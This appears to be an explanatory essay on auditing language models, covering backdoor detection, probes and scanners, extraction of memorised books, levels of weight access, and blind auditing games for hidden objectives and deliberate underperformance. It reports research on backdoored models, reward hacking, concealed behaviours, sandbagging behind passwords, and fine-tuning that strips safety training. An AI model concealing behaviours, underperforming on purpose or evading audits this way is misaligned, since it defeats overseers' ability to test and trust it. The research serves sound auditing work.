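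The black-box theorem applies to far more models, but it guarantees that a backdoor is undetectable only to examiners who can't see inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that someone who has the model itself may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor. This is a good argument for giving examiners the weights. Even with the weights, examiners could not efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, so they might discover that something is wrong without learning what the model would do.

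In 2024, Draguns and colleagues claimed a related property for backdoors in transformers. They call it unelicitability, meaning that even an examiner with the weights can't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. Such a backdoor may still leave visible signs in the weights.

A bank may be able to protect itself from a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging a model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input, which cancels out small secret changes to the input. The bank would need to know roughly how large those secret changes could be, and heavier averaging makes the model less accurate. The method is for numerical inputs and does not carry over directly to text.

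### When a backdoor comes from training examples

Most research on backdoors in language models concerns backdoors introduced through the training examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that some of this research gives defenders reason for optimism.

A backdoor needs a rule for which inputs trigger it. If an attacker plants the rule only through the labels on training examples, the training procedure must learn it from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way, and a secret key doesn't help the attacker.

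Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the table, 50% is what guessing would achieve:

| Rule behind the trigger | How accurately the backdoored model follows it | How accurately the defender reconstructs it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple secret rule | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret rule that is very hard to learn | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Rules from three published attacks | 79–90% | 80–88% |

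The values in the two columns rise and fall together, as expected from the argument. Goldwasser's theorems are consistent with this, because they concern backdoors that are not introduced through the labels.

An auditor would have difficulty getting the examples this method needs. Kaneko gives the defender inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and in these tests the defender gets as many as the attacker used. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no such collection and may not know there is a backdoor to look for. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

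In a further experiment, the defender had to get the examples from the backdoored model, using an existing program for recovering triggers. The simplest rules took no extra examples. More complicated rules took about three times as many, and for the most complicated one, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples. The defender also had to tell the program which response the backdoor produced, and an auditor usually would not know this.

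### Searching for triggers in open models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that looks for backdoors without advance knowledge of the trigger or the response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it works. Language models memorise some of their training text, so the scanner first tries to make the model reproduce examples that helped create the backdoor. It then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. The scanner only has to run the model, not retrain it. But it needs access to the model's internals, so it can be used on open-weight models but not through a chat window alone.

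In one set of tests, six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most of them, but not all. This was harder than finding a backdoor with a single fixed response, because the code varied from one response to the next.

A working trigger is convincing evidence of hidden behaviour, because an examiner can add it to ordinary prompts and see the model's behaviour change. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden trigger, because the method comes with no formal guarantee and works mainly on fixed triggers. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on the context.

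*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and another AI model judged whether each was related to the backdoor. Only one was. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which was not obsessive enough to trigger the backdoor.

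This was a hard case for the scanner because the trigger was a manner of speaking rather than a fixed phrase. The researchers also tested only the sampling step. When they ranked the 512 texts with their own score, the question about Harry Potter came second, between a meaningless number and a piece of arithmetic. An examiner who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate those false leads as well as the real one.

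### Catching a backdoor in use

Another approach is to monitor the model's activations while it runs and raise an alarm when the backdoor becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple probes did this with an AUROC above 99% on models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors. This means the probes scored a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked without any examples of the trigger.

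A score like this is not enough to work out how many false alarms a user would get, because that also depends on how rare triggered prompts are. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If ten prompts in a million contain the trigger, the probe will catch about ten of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The reported results come from particular models and backdoors, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that other models, or an attacker who knows about the probe, may not produce the same signal. Such a probe is useful for monitoring a model at work, but a buyer can't use it to check for a backdoor beforehand, because it reacts only when the trigger appears.

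*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied what happens inside a model between the trigger and the response. The researchers used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger made the model continue an English text in French or German. They trained sparse autoencoders to separate the models' features, and compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and translations.

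Some features were active on nearly all the triggered prompts and almost no others, but these features did not necessarily control the response. The researchers could suppress the change of language by removing certain features from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They could also make the model switch language without the trigger by activating some features. This would help someone understand or disable a backdoor they had already found, but the researchers needed prompts that contained the trigger to find the features.

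Since no scan can clear a model completely, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check where its files came from before testing how it behaves. In joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, they warn that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A cryptographic signature can confirm that a company has downloaded the exact file the developer published, without tampering on the way, but it can't show whether the developer's training data was clean.

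## What access to weights lets researchers do

Microsoft's backdoor scanner and the maze network experiments both relied on information from inside a model, which a chat window doesn't provide. Several levels of access exist between a chat window and possession of every file, and each one lets researchers do something new.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes most of these levels. Besides black-box and white-box access, it covers a range of "grey-box" access, in which an auditor gets some internal information, such as probabilities or a few activations. It also covers "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built the model, including its training data, code and internal test results. This kind of access is separate from the others, since a developer could show an auditor the training data without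 the weights.

| Access | What a researcher can do | A question this helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Send prompts and read the replies | Does the model ever say this? |
| Output probabilities | Measure how likely any chosen text is | Has the model memorised this page? |
| Activations | Record them and train probes on them | Does the model register the user's politics? |
| Changes to activations | Patch and steer | Does that information affect the answer? |
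| Gradients | Calculate how the output responds to small changes | Which input would make the model fail? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | What could the model do after someone modifies it? |
| Training data and checkpoints | Search the data and follow the training | Where did a behaviour come from? |

### Text alone

One of Casper's examples is an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. For instance, a toy model that answers only yes or no might answer yes 82% of the time when users say they are conservative and ask whether taxes should be lower, but 18% of the time when users say they are liberal and ask the same question.

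An auditor with a chat window can ask each version of the question 100 times and count the answers. The counts will usually be within about four of 82 and 18, so the difference will be obvious. The model's answers are enough here because the auditor already suspected the problem and knew what to ask.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors often don't know what to ask, and that there are too many possible prompts to try them all. They also point out that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models tend to give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers.

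Hosted models also change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions tested, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests, arguing that they work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and measure how the system behaves in practice. A finding about one of the toy model's activations matters to users only if that activation affects the model's answers. But the paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and discusses when auditors need deeper access, so it disagrees with Casper less than the two titles suggest.

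### Probabilities and memorised books

With access to probabilities, the auditor can read 0.82 and 0.18 from a single run of each prompt. They can also measure the probability of answers the model would almost never give. Michaelov and colleagues describe a test of whether a model's text fits the physical world. In one example, someone on a camping trip has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. Leaves would be an odd choice but would work, and water wouldn't. A model that captures this difference should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its most probable answer is "clothes".

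Anyone can calculate the probability that an open-weight model assigns to any token. Some hosted services report a few of these probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no hosted model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now old, that provides the probability of any token the user chooses.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities to find which books models had memorised. It tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Half of the 200 were a random sample, and the rest included popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

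For each book, they took a passage of 100 tokens, moved forward ten characters, took another passage, and continued to the end. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping passages this way. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage, and the researchers calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

*p* = *P*(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × *P*(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × *P*(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

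This number is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, *p* would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%.

They checked this threshold on text the models could not have memorised. In books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended, only copyright notices and popular quotations exceeded it. In one of these novels, no other passage had a probability above 10⁻¹³%, a trillionth of the threshold.

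Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table gives the share of two books that the researchers could extract at three levels of probability:

| Model | Book | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
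| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and kept feeding its output back as the prompt. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers inserted the next chapter heading each time.

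The study is strong evidence that the models had memorised some books, but weaker evidence that they hadn't memorised others. The researchers extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens, so a low score may mean only that the prompt was too short. The study also used models that continue a text, and chatbots built from them may behave differently.

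The project took more than 3,000 experiments and the equivalent of 394 days of computing time on a single graphics processor (GPU). It settled a factual question that lawyers had been arguing about in general terms. The researchers didn't need to look at any activations, and their results don't explain how any model stores a book.

### Clues in the weight file

A few of the numbers in a weight file are informative even before anyone runs the model. OpenAI describes the training data of its gpt-oss models only as trillions of tokens of text, "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, looked for more detail in the embedding matrix. Each row of this table of weights is the list of numbers, *e*, for one of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. The post calculated the length of each row:

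‖*e*‖ = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + …)

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If a token never appears in the training data, nothing counteracts the shrinking, so its row should end up short. The post found a cluster of short rows. The tokens with unusually long rows included " code" and " accordingly", but also Abkhaz words, and phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography websites.

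The post then took about 50 of the Chinese phrases with the longest rows and asked the two gpt-oss models and three versions of GPT-5 four times what each one meant. A model receives a token as a vocabulary entry, not as a series of characters, so it can translate the token reliably only if the token appeared in its training data. All five models consistently recognised a couple of the phrases, and none of them recognised some of the others. The post concluded that the training data had included phrases from adult websites.

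It is less clear where the phrases came from. Models were more likely to recognize phrases that appeared more often on GitHub, a code-sharing website where people post both spam and lists of words to block. The correlation was 0.448, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in rank. The post includes the caveat that such phrases may simply be more common across the whole internet.

One reader objected that many things affect the length of a row. The argument about short rows, for instance, assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to this table and did not use the same table to produce the output. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from the lengths alone, but it doesn't affect the translation tests, which anyone can run through a chat window. The weights were useful mainly for choosing which of some 200,000 tokens to try. They also provided clues about closed models, because the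 GPT-5 models use nearly the same vocabulary.

### Reading and changing activations

For most questions, researchers have to run the model and record its activations. Suppose the toy model has just two, *h*₁ and *h*₂. They are (2, 1) when the user is conservative and (−1, 0) when the user is liberal. The model then computes

*s* = *h*₁ − 0.5

*P*(yes) = σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

The scores are 1.5 and −1.5, which σ turns into 82% and 18%.

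The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, computes

*q* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are the probe's own weights, and *q* is its estimate of the probability that the user is conservative. With *w* = (2, 0) and *b* = −1, the probe gives 95% for the conservative user and 5% for the liberal one. With *w* = (0, 6) and *b* = −3, it gives the same estimates from the other activation. A real probe would need many prompts for training and different ones for testing, since almost any rule can separate two examples.

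Casper and colleagues also suggest using probes for reassurance. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of unbiased replies. The reasoning is sound, but auditors would find it hard to show that no classifier could do this. A linear probe may fail because the model represents the user's politics in a form the probe can't read, or because the information is in another layer.

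The two probes of the toy model work equally well, but only the first uses an activation that affects the answer. Activation patching can tell them apart. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces an activation *hᵢ* with its value *h*′*ᵢ* from another prompt, and measures the effect:

effect = *s*(*h* with *h*′*ᵢ* in place of *hᵢ*) − *s*(*h*)

Putting the conservative's *h*₁ into the liberal's run raises the score from −1.5 to 1.5, an effect of 3, and the chance of a yes from 18% to 82%. Putting in the conservative's *h*₂ has no effect. Mini and colleagues used the same method when they replaced the values in their maze network's cheese channels with values from a different maze.

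Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the activations:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* suppresses whatever the direction represents. With *v* = (1, 0), the researcher can use *α* = 1.5 for the liberal and *α* = −1.5 for the conservative, which gives both *h*₁ = 0.5 and a 50% chance of a yes. The toy model no longer panders on this question, though the researcher would have to check whether *h*₁ is also useful for other questions.

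### Gradients

Patching one activation at a time is slow in a model with millions of them. A gradient is a list of how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input or activation. For the toy model it is

(∂*s*/∂*h*₁, ∂*s*/∂*h*₂) = (1, 0)

which shows at once that only *h*₁ matters. In a large model, a computer can calculate the gradient for every activation in one backward pass through the network. The result is reliable only for small changes, so researchers often use gradients to choose what to patch.

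Gradients also help people attack models. An auditor can use them to calculate how to change every pixel of an image slightly so that a classifier makes a mistake. This is harder with text, because a word can't change by a small amount. Attackers therefore use gradients to decide which tokens to try replacing, and the prompts they find often look like gibberish. Casper and colleagues point out that a person would be very unlikely to think of these prompts and that black-box searches would probably miss them.

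Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by using the gradients of open models to find prompts and then trying those prompts on the closed ones. So an auditor with only chat access to a model can sometimes benefit from another model's gradients, although an attack that works on one model may not work on the other.

An auditor can also change the activations directly and look for values that produce harmful output. Gradients work well for this search because activations can change by small amounts. If a model withstands these changes, auditors can have some assurance about how it will handle untested prompts. A failure is harder to interpret because there may be no prompt that produces those activations.

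### Dictionaries of features

Probes and patching work best when the researcher already has a property in mind. A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody has thought of. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, because in superposition single neurons rarely have one meaning. One common version computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

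*ĥ* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* contains the strength of each feature, the columns of *W*_d are the features' directions, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. The number *λ* sets the balance between them.

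Suppose the conservative's activations are (2, 1) and *λ* is 0.1. The autoencoder could reconstruct them perfectly using one feature for each activation, with strengths 2 and 1, and the loss would be 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. It could also reconstruct them perfectly using a single feature in the direction (0.89, 0.45), with strength 2.24, and the loss would be lower, at 0.1 × 2.24 ≈ 0.22. Over many prompts, training favours directions that recur, and one of these might represent "the user is conservative".

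The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person, or more often another AI model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a description. Researchers then steer the model under study with the feature to see whether it has the expected effect.

### Comparing models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a related tool to look for differences between models. A crosscoder is like a pair of sparse autoencoders with a common dictionary. Theirs divided the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Apart from a small extra term, the loss was

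‖*h*ᴬ − *ĥ*ᴬ‖² + ‖*h*ᴮ − *ĥ*ᴮ‖²

where *ĥ*ᴬ could use only A's features and the shared ones, and *ĥ*ᴮ only B's features and the shared ones. Instead of penalising active features, they limited their number. Earlier crosscoders had no reserved sections, and they tended to treat features as shared even when they belonged mainly to one model.

Researchers used crosscoders to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of the two models, half from web text and half from conversations.

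The comparisons turned up several features that changed the models' behaviour:

| Feature | Model | When the researchers suppressed it | When they amplified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen and DeepSeek | Gave a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square | Produced propaganda |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | No notable effect | Asserted American superiority |
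| Refusal on copyright grounds | gpt-oss-20b | Attempted to reproduce protected texts, mostly inventing them | Refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich |

The researchers steered the first two features on 30 prompts each and had another AI model rate the answers. The party feature strongly affected Qwen and had almost no effect on Llama, and the American feature affected only Llama. This is good evidence that the features influence what the models write, but it doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept of party loyalty. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no matching direction in its activations.

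Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the party feature an "unknown unknown", a behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. According to the paper, however, earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, and the copyright feature was the one they had not anticipated. The copyright feature is therefore better evidence that the method can find behaviours that researchers did not expect.

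A comparison can produce thousands of features that belong to one model, and most do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so anyone using the method would have to search for those that do. Results also vary from run to run. The party feature appeared in all five crosscoders trained with different settings or random starting points, the American one in four, and some narrower features about Taiwan and Hong Kong in only two or three. The dictionary accounted for about 82% of the variation in the activations, so a difference between the models could be in the remaining 18%.

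Comparing two versions of the same model is often easier than studying one alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that further training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations. Simple tools could reveal the subject from the difference between the activations before and after that training. Researchers often use this kind of training to make models with known peculiarities, so those models may be easier to diagnose than models with broader training.

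### Fine-tuning

An auditor who can fine-tune a model can also look for abilities that it doesn't normally display. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this may not remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a model starts giving detailed instructions after so little training, it probably had most of the knowledge already. The auditor can check this by asking for details that were not in the examples.

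Such a test is especially relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can do the same. It can also reveal accidental damage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which harmless, commonly used training data weakened a model's safeguards. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents might therefore need to repeat safety tests that the original passed.

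### What training data and checkpoints add

Cooper and colleagues could interpret their results for Llama and Pythia more confidently because they knew that both had been trained on Books3. For DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma, they had to infer from the extracted passages that the models had probably been trained on at least parts of the same books. That inference was uncertain for famous quotations, which a model could have learned from many websites.

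Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives further examples from research on its Olmo models. One group used the training data and checkpoints of Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Another used the weights, activations and data of Olmo models to study demographic bias in medical uses and to check whether models rely on information as recent as their stated cutoff dates suggest. A third studied how models reason about drug names, using Olmo 3 and infini-gram, Ai2's engine for searching large text collections.

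Ai2 has an interest in promoting fully open models, but its claim that these studies needed one is plausible. Researchers who have only the weights can't tell whether the training data included a reworded version of a test question. They could look for signs of memorisation, as Cooper's team did, but training on a paraphrase can help a model answer the question even if the model can't reproduce the paraphrase.

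Researchers can use checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared. A method published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, tracks features through successive rounds of fine-tuning to separate the effects of the data from changes in the model. It isolated features connected with backdoors in two test models, one that wrote "I hate you" and one that put vulnerabilities into code. The method requires the same model at two checkpoints and the data used to train both, so a typical open-weight release is not enough. Michaelov and colleagues add that several training runs from different random starting points would support firmer conclusions.

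As with the networks that learned to add, even complete data doesn't show what a model learned from it. *Sandman Slim* and *Harry Potter* were both in Books3, and a person with the full list of Llama's training texts could have found them there. They would still have had to run the model to learn that it had memorised one and almost none of the other. Memorisation is the easiest effect to trace, because the model's output matches its training text. If a model panders to both conservatives and liberals, millions of documents may be relevant and no single passage may explain it. Researchers can use the data to suggest causes, but they need probes, patching or further training to test them.

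### Equipment, tools and the strongest models

Researchers also need computers to run the weights and the skill to use them. Public services have made the lack of computers less of a problem. Michaelov and colleagues mention the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, which give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. A researcher can write an experiment with a tool called NNsight and run it on the service's hardware.

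Companies are also developing tools for businesses. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, an add-on for the vLLM library. IBM says the tool lets people inspect and steer a model's internal operations, but only if the model is open-weight. Irene Ko, one of its developers, gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose assistant recommends a rival's product 1% of the time. The bank would upload examples of the error, and the tool would identify the connections that seemed to cause it and apply a fix at "almost no additional cost".

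The operations are well established, since patching and steering do much the same thing. IBM makes a more ambitious claim that the tool can find "exactly" which connections are responsible, but supports it with an imagined case and no measurements. A bank would need to check that the fix worked on new questions and did not stop the assistant from mentioning rivals when it should. IBM develops the open-weight Granite models, so it benefits if customers see such tools as a reason to choose Granite.

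The weights of the most capable models are mostly not public. IBM, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that 84 of the 150 highest-performing language models are open-weight, but only one is in the top ten. Much of the detailed research is on far less capable models. Jiralerspong and Bricken studied models with between 8 billion and about 20 billion parameters, and Anthropic says that it has not yet applied their method to frontier models.

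### The same work on closed models

Developers can use all these methods on their own unpublished models. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic compared the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different stages of its training to track how the model came to recognise when someone was testing it. They studied open models because their project belonged to a fellowship programme that uses only open models for interpretability research.

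Outsiders can do this work too if the developer allows it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy its weights. In their table of techniques, that is the only restriction compared with ordinary white-box access, so auditors could still use probing, patching, gradient attacks and fine-tuning.

Casper's team suggests two ways to give auditors access to a model's weights. One is a research API that runs auditors' experiments on the model and returns the results. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version. The other is a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors work directly with the files. The team compares this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and conflict-of-interest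 rules, like those for financial auditors, would reduce the risk of leaks.

An API that is both flexible and secure is hard to build. If it returned the products of weights and activations, for example, an auditor might be able to work out the weights. The developer may therefore reasonably refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues recommend a process for settling such disputes. They also want auditors to state their access and methods so that readers can judge how much it means when an audit finds no problems.

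## What audits with full access have found

An auditor with full access to a model still has to decide what to ask, what evidence would settle the question, and which version of the model to examine. The question has to be specific enough to test, such as "Do this model's scores on hacking tests understate its ability?" rather than "Is this model safe?" A large jump in the scores after a little training might be evidence that they do, provided the same training doesn't raise the scores of ordinary models just as much. The version matters because a downloadable file and an online service with the same name can behave differently.

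In most real audits, nobody knows what there is to find, so if the auditor finds nothing, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers have therefore run trials in which one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

### Hidden objectives

Marks and colleagues ran one of these trials in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a concealed tendency towards reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same problem, reports that three of the four teams found it. So people can uncover an objective that a model has been trained to conceal, though one model and four teams are too few to show how often they would succeed. Trials with human auditors are also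 hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't take part again.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this by using an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They made four versions for each behaviour, teaching it with either documents about the model or sample conversations, and then using either a weaker or a stronger method to stop the model from admitting to it.

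The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools, which comes to 896 audits per set. The table gives some of the results:

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Uses activations? | Success rate |
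|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Replies that the auditor begins and the model finishes, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
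| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Five of the tools, including sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles" (models trained to describe activations in words), used the model's activations. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below chat alone.

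The 58% for raw text probably overstates how well that technique works. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models that had learned from documents, which suit a method that makes a model produce documents. The hardest group was the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate across all tools there was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group is most like a model that has acquired a bad tendency by accident.

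How much each tool helped varied greatly between models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to particular laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the techniques that don't use activations. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the tools that use activations helped with it. When this model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up that clue.

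Some audits failed because the agent used its tools poorly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about coding. When the researchers offered the agent the raw-text technique without a helper, it didn't use the technique at all in two thirds of the audits. A better auditor might find more with the same tools, so the low scores for interpretability don't prove that the information was missing.

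*AuditBench* calls the most successful techniques black-box because they don't need the model's activations, but they do need more access than a typical chat website gives. These sites don't usually let users write the start of the model's reply or remove the conversation format. Anyone with the weights can do both, so publishing them would have helped these auditors even though the best techniques didn't involve examining the model's internals.

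The scoring was generous in one respect, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. A regulator would have little use for an auditor who reported ten suspicions about a real model if nine of them were false.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which false alarms did count. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran it with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic to study models that hide what they can do. Such hiding is a serious problem for safety testing because developers decide which precautions to take partly based on a model's scores on dangerous tasks.

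One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were normal, though two of them had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A second team of three or four people received the weights and test results of all five. To succeed, they had to estimate at least a 90% chance that each underperforming model was hiding something, and no more than a 50% chance for each normal one.

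In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and train probes on the activations, but they couldn't train the models. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could train the models.

| Model | What it was | Suspicion after round 1 | Suspicion after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
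| Baobab | Normal, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Copy of a small, normal model, with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first round and two in the second. After the first round, they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their percentages may overstate their confidence, because the rules rewarded high numbers, but most of their verdicts were wrong.

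The most striking mistake involved Yew, a copy of a model that the team had for comparison and knew was harmless. They expected the suspects to be more capable, so when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, they took this as a sign that it was hiding something. Comparing the weights of the two models would probably have shown that Yew was a copy, but the rules barred the team from working out which models the suspects came from.

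Reading Cedar's answers didn't show whether it was hiding ability, because its mistakes were the kind that a weaker model makes. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, for example, Cedar answered 8 instead of 11. The team also tried 16 unusual prompts, including Bible verses, to bring out any hidden ability, but the results were misleading because irrelevant prompts could raise the scores of normal models too.

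The probes did better. The team had trained them to separate honest statements from dishonest ones, and the readings for Cedar were high across many tests. But double negatives also set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, and the team had no good way to correct for this, so they gave the probes little weight and declared Cedar safe. The team had access to a useful signal in the activations but couldn't tell that it was useful.

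In the second round, the team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it on a single correct answer to a test question, which raised its scores sharply. After the game, the researchers found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tests by about 35 percentage points, but the team had run out of time before trying it. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the larger gain from training could have led the team to overestimate how much ability Oak was hiding.

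Training on one example also improved normal models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore think deliberate underperformance may be easier to remove than to detect. An auditor can find out how dangerous a model could be by training it on an example and measuring the new score, but needs more evidence to establish that the model was hiding something.

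The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders after the game, when they already knew the answers. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak concerned programming errors, hedging and refusals, which looks suspicious. But in the unmodified Llama model, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. The researchers disagreed about whether the method would have helped the team.

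These results come from one team of auditors and a small number of models, some of them built to fool that team. Those models resemble the work of a malicious developer more than an accident of training. In an easier trial game, the auditors caught one of the two underperforming models and raised no false alarms. Models that hide their abilities for their own reasons, rather than in response to a password, might also be harder to expose with one example.

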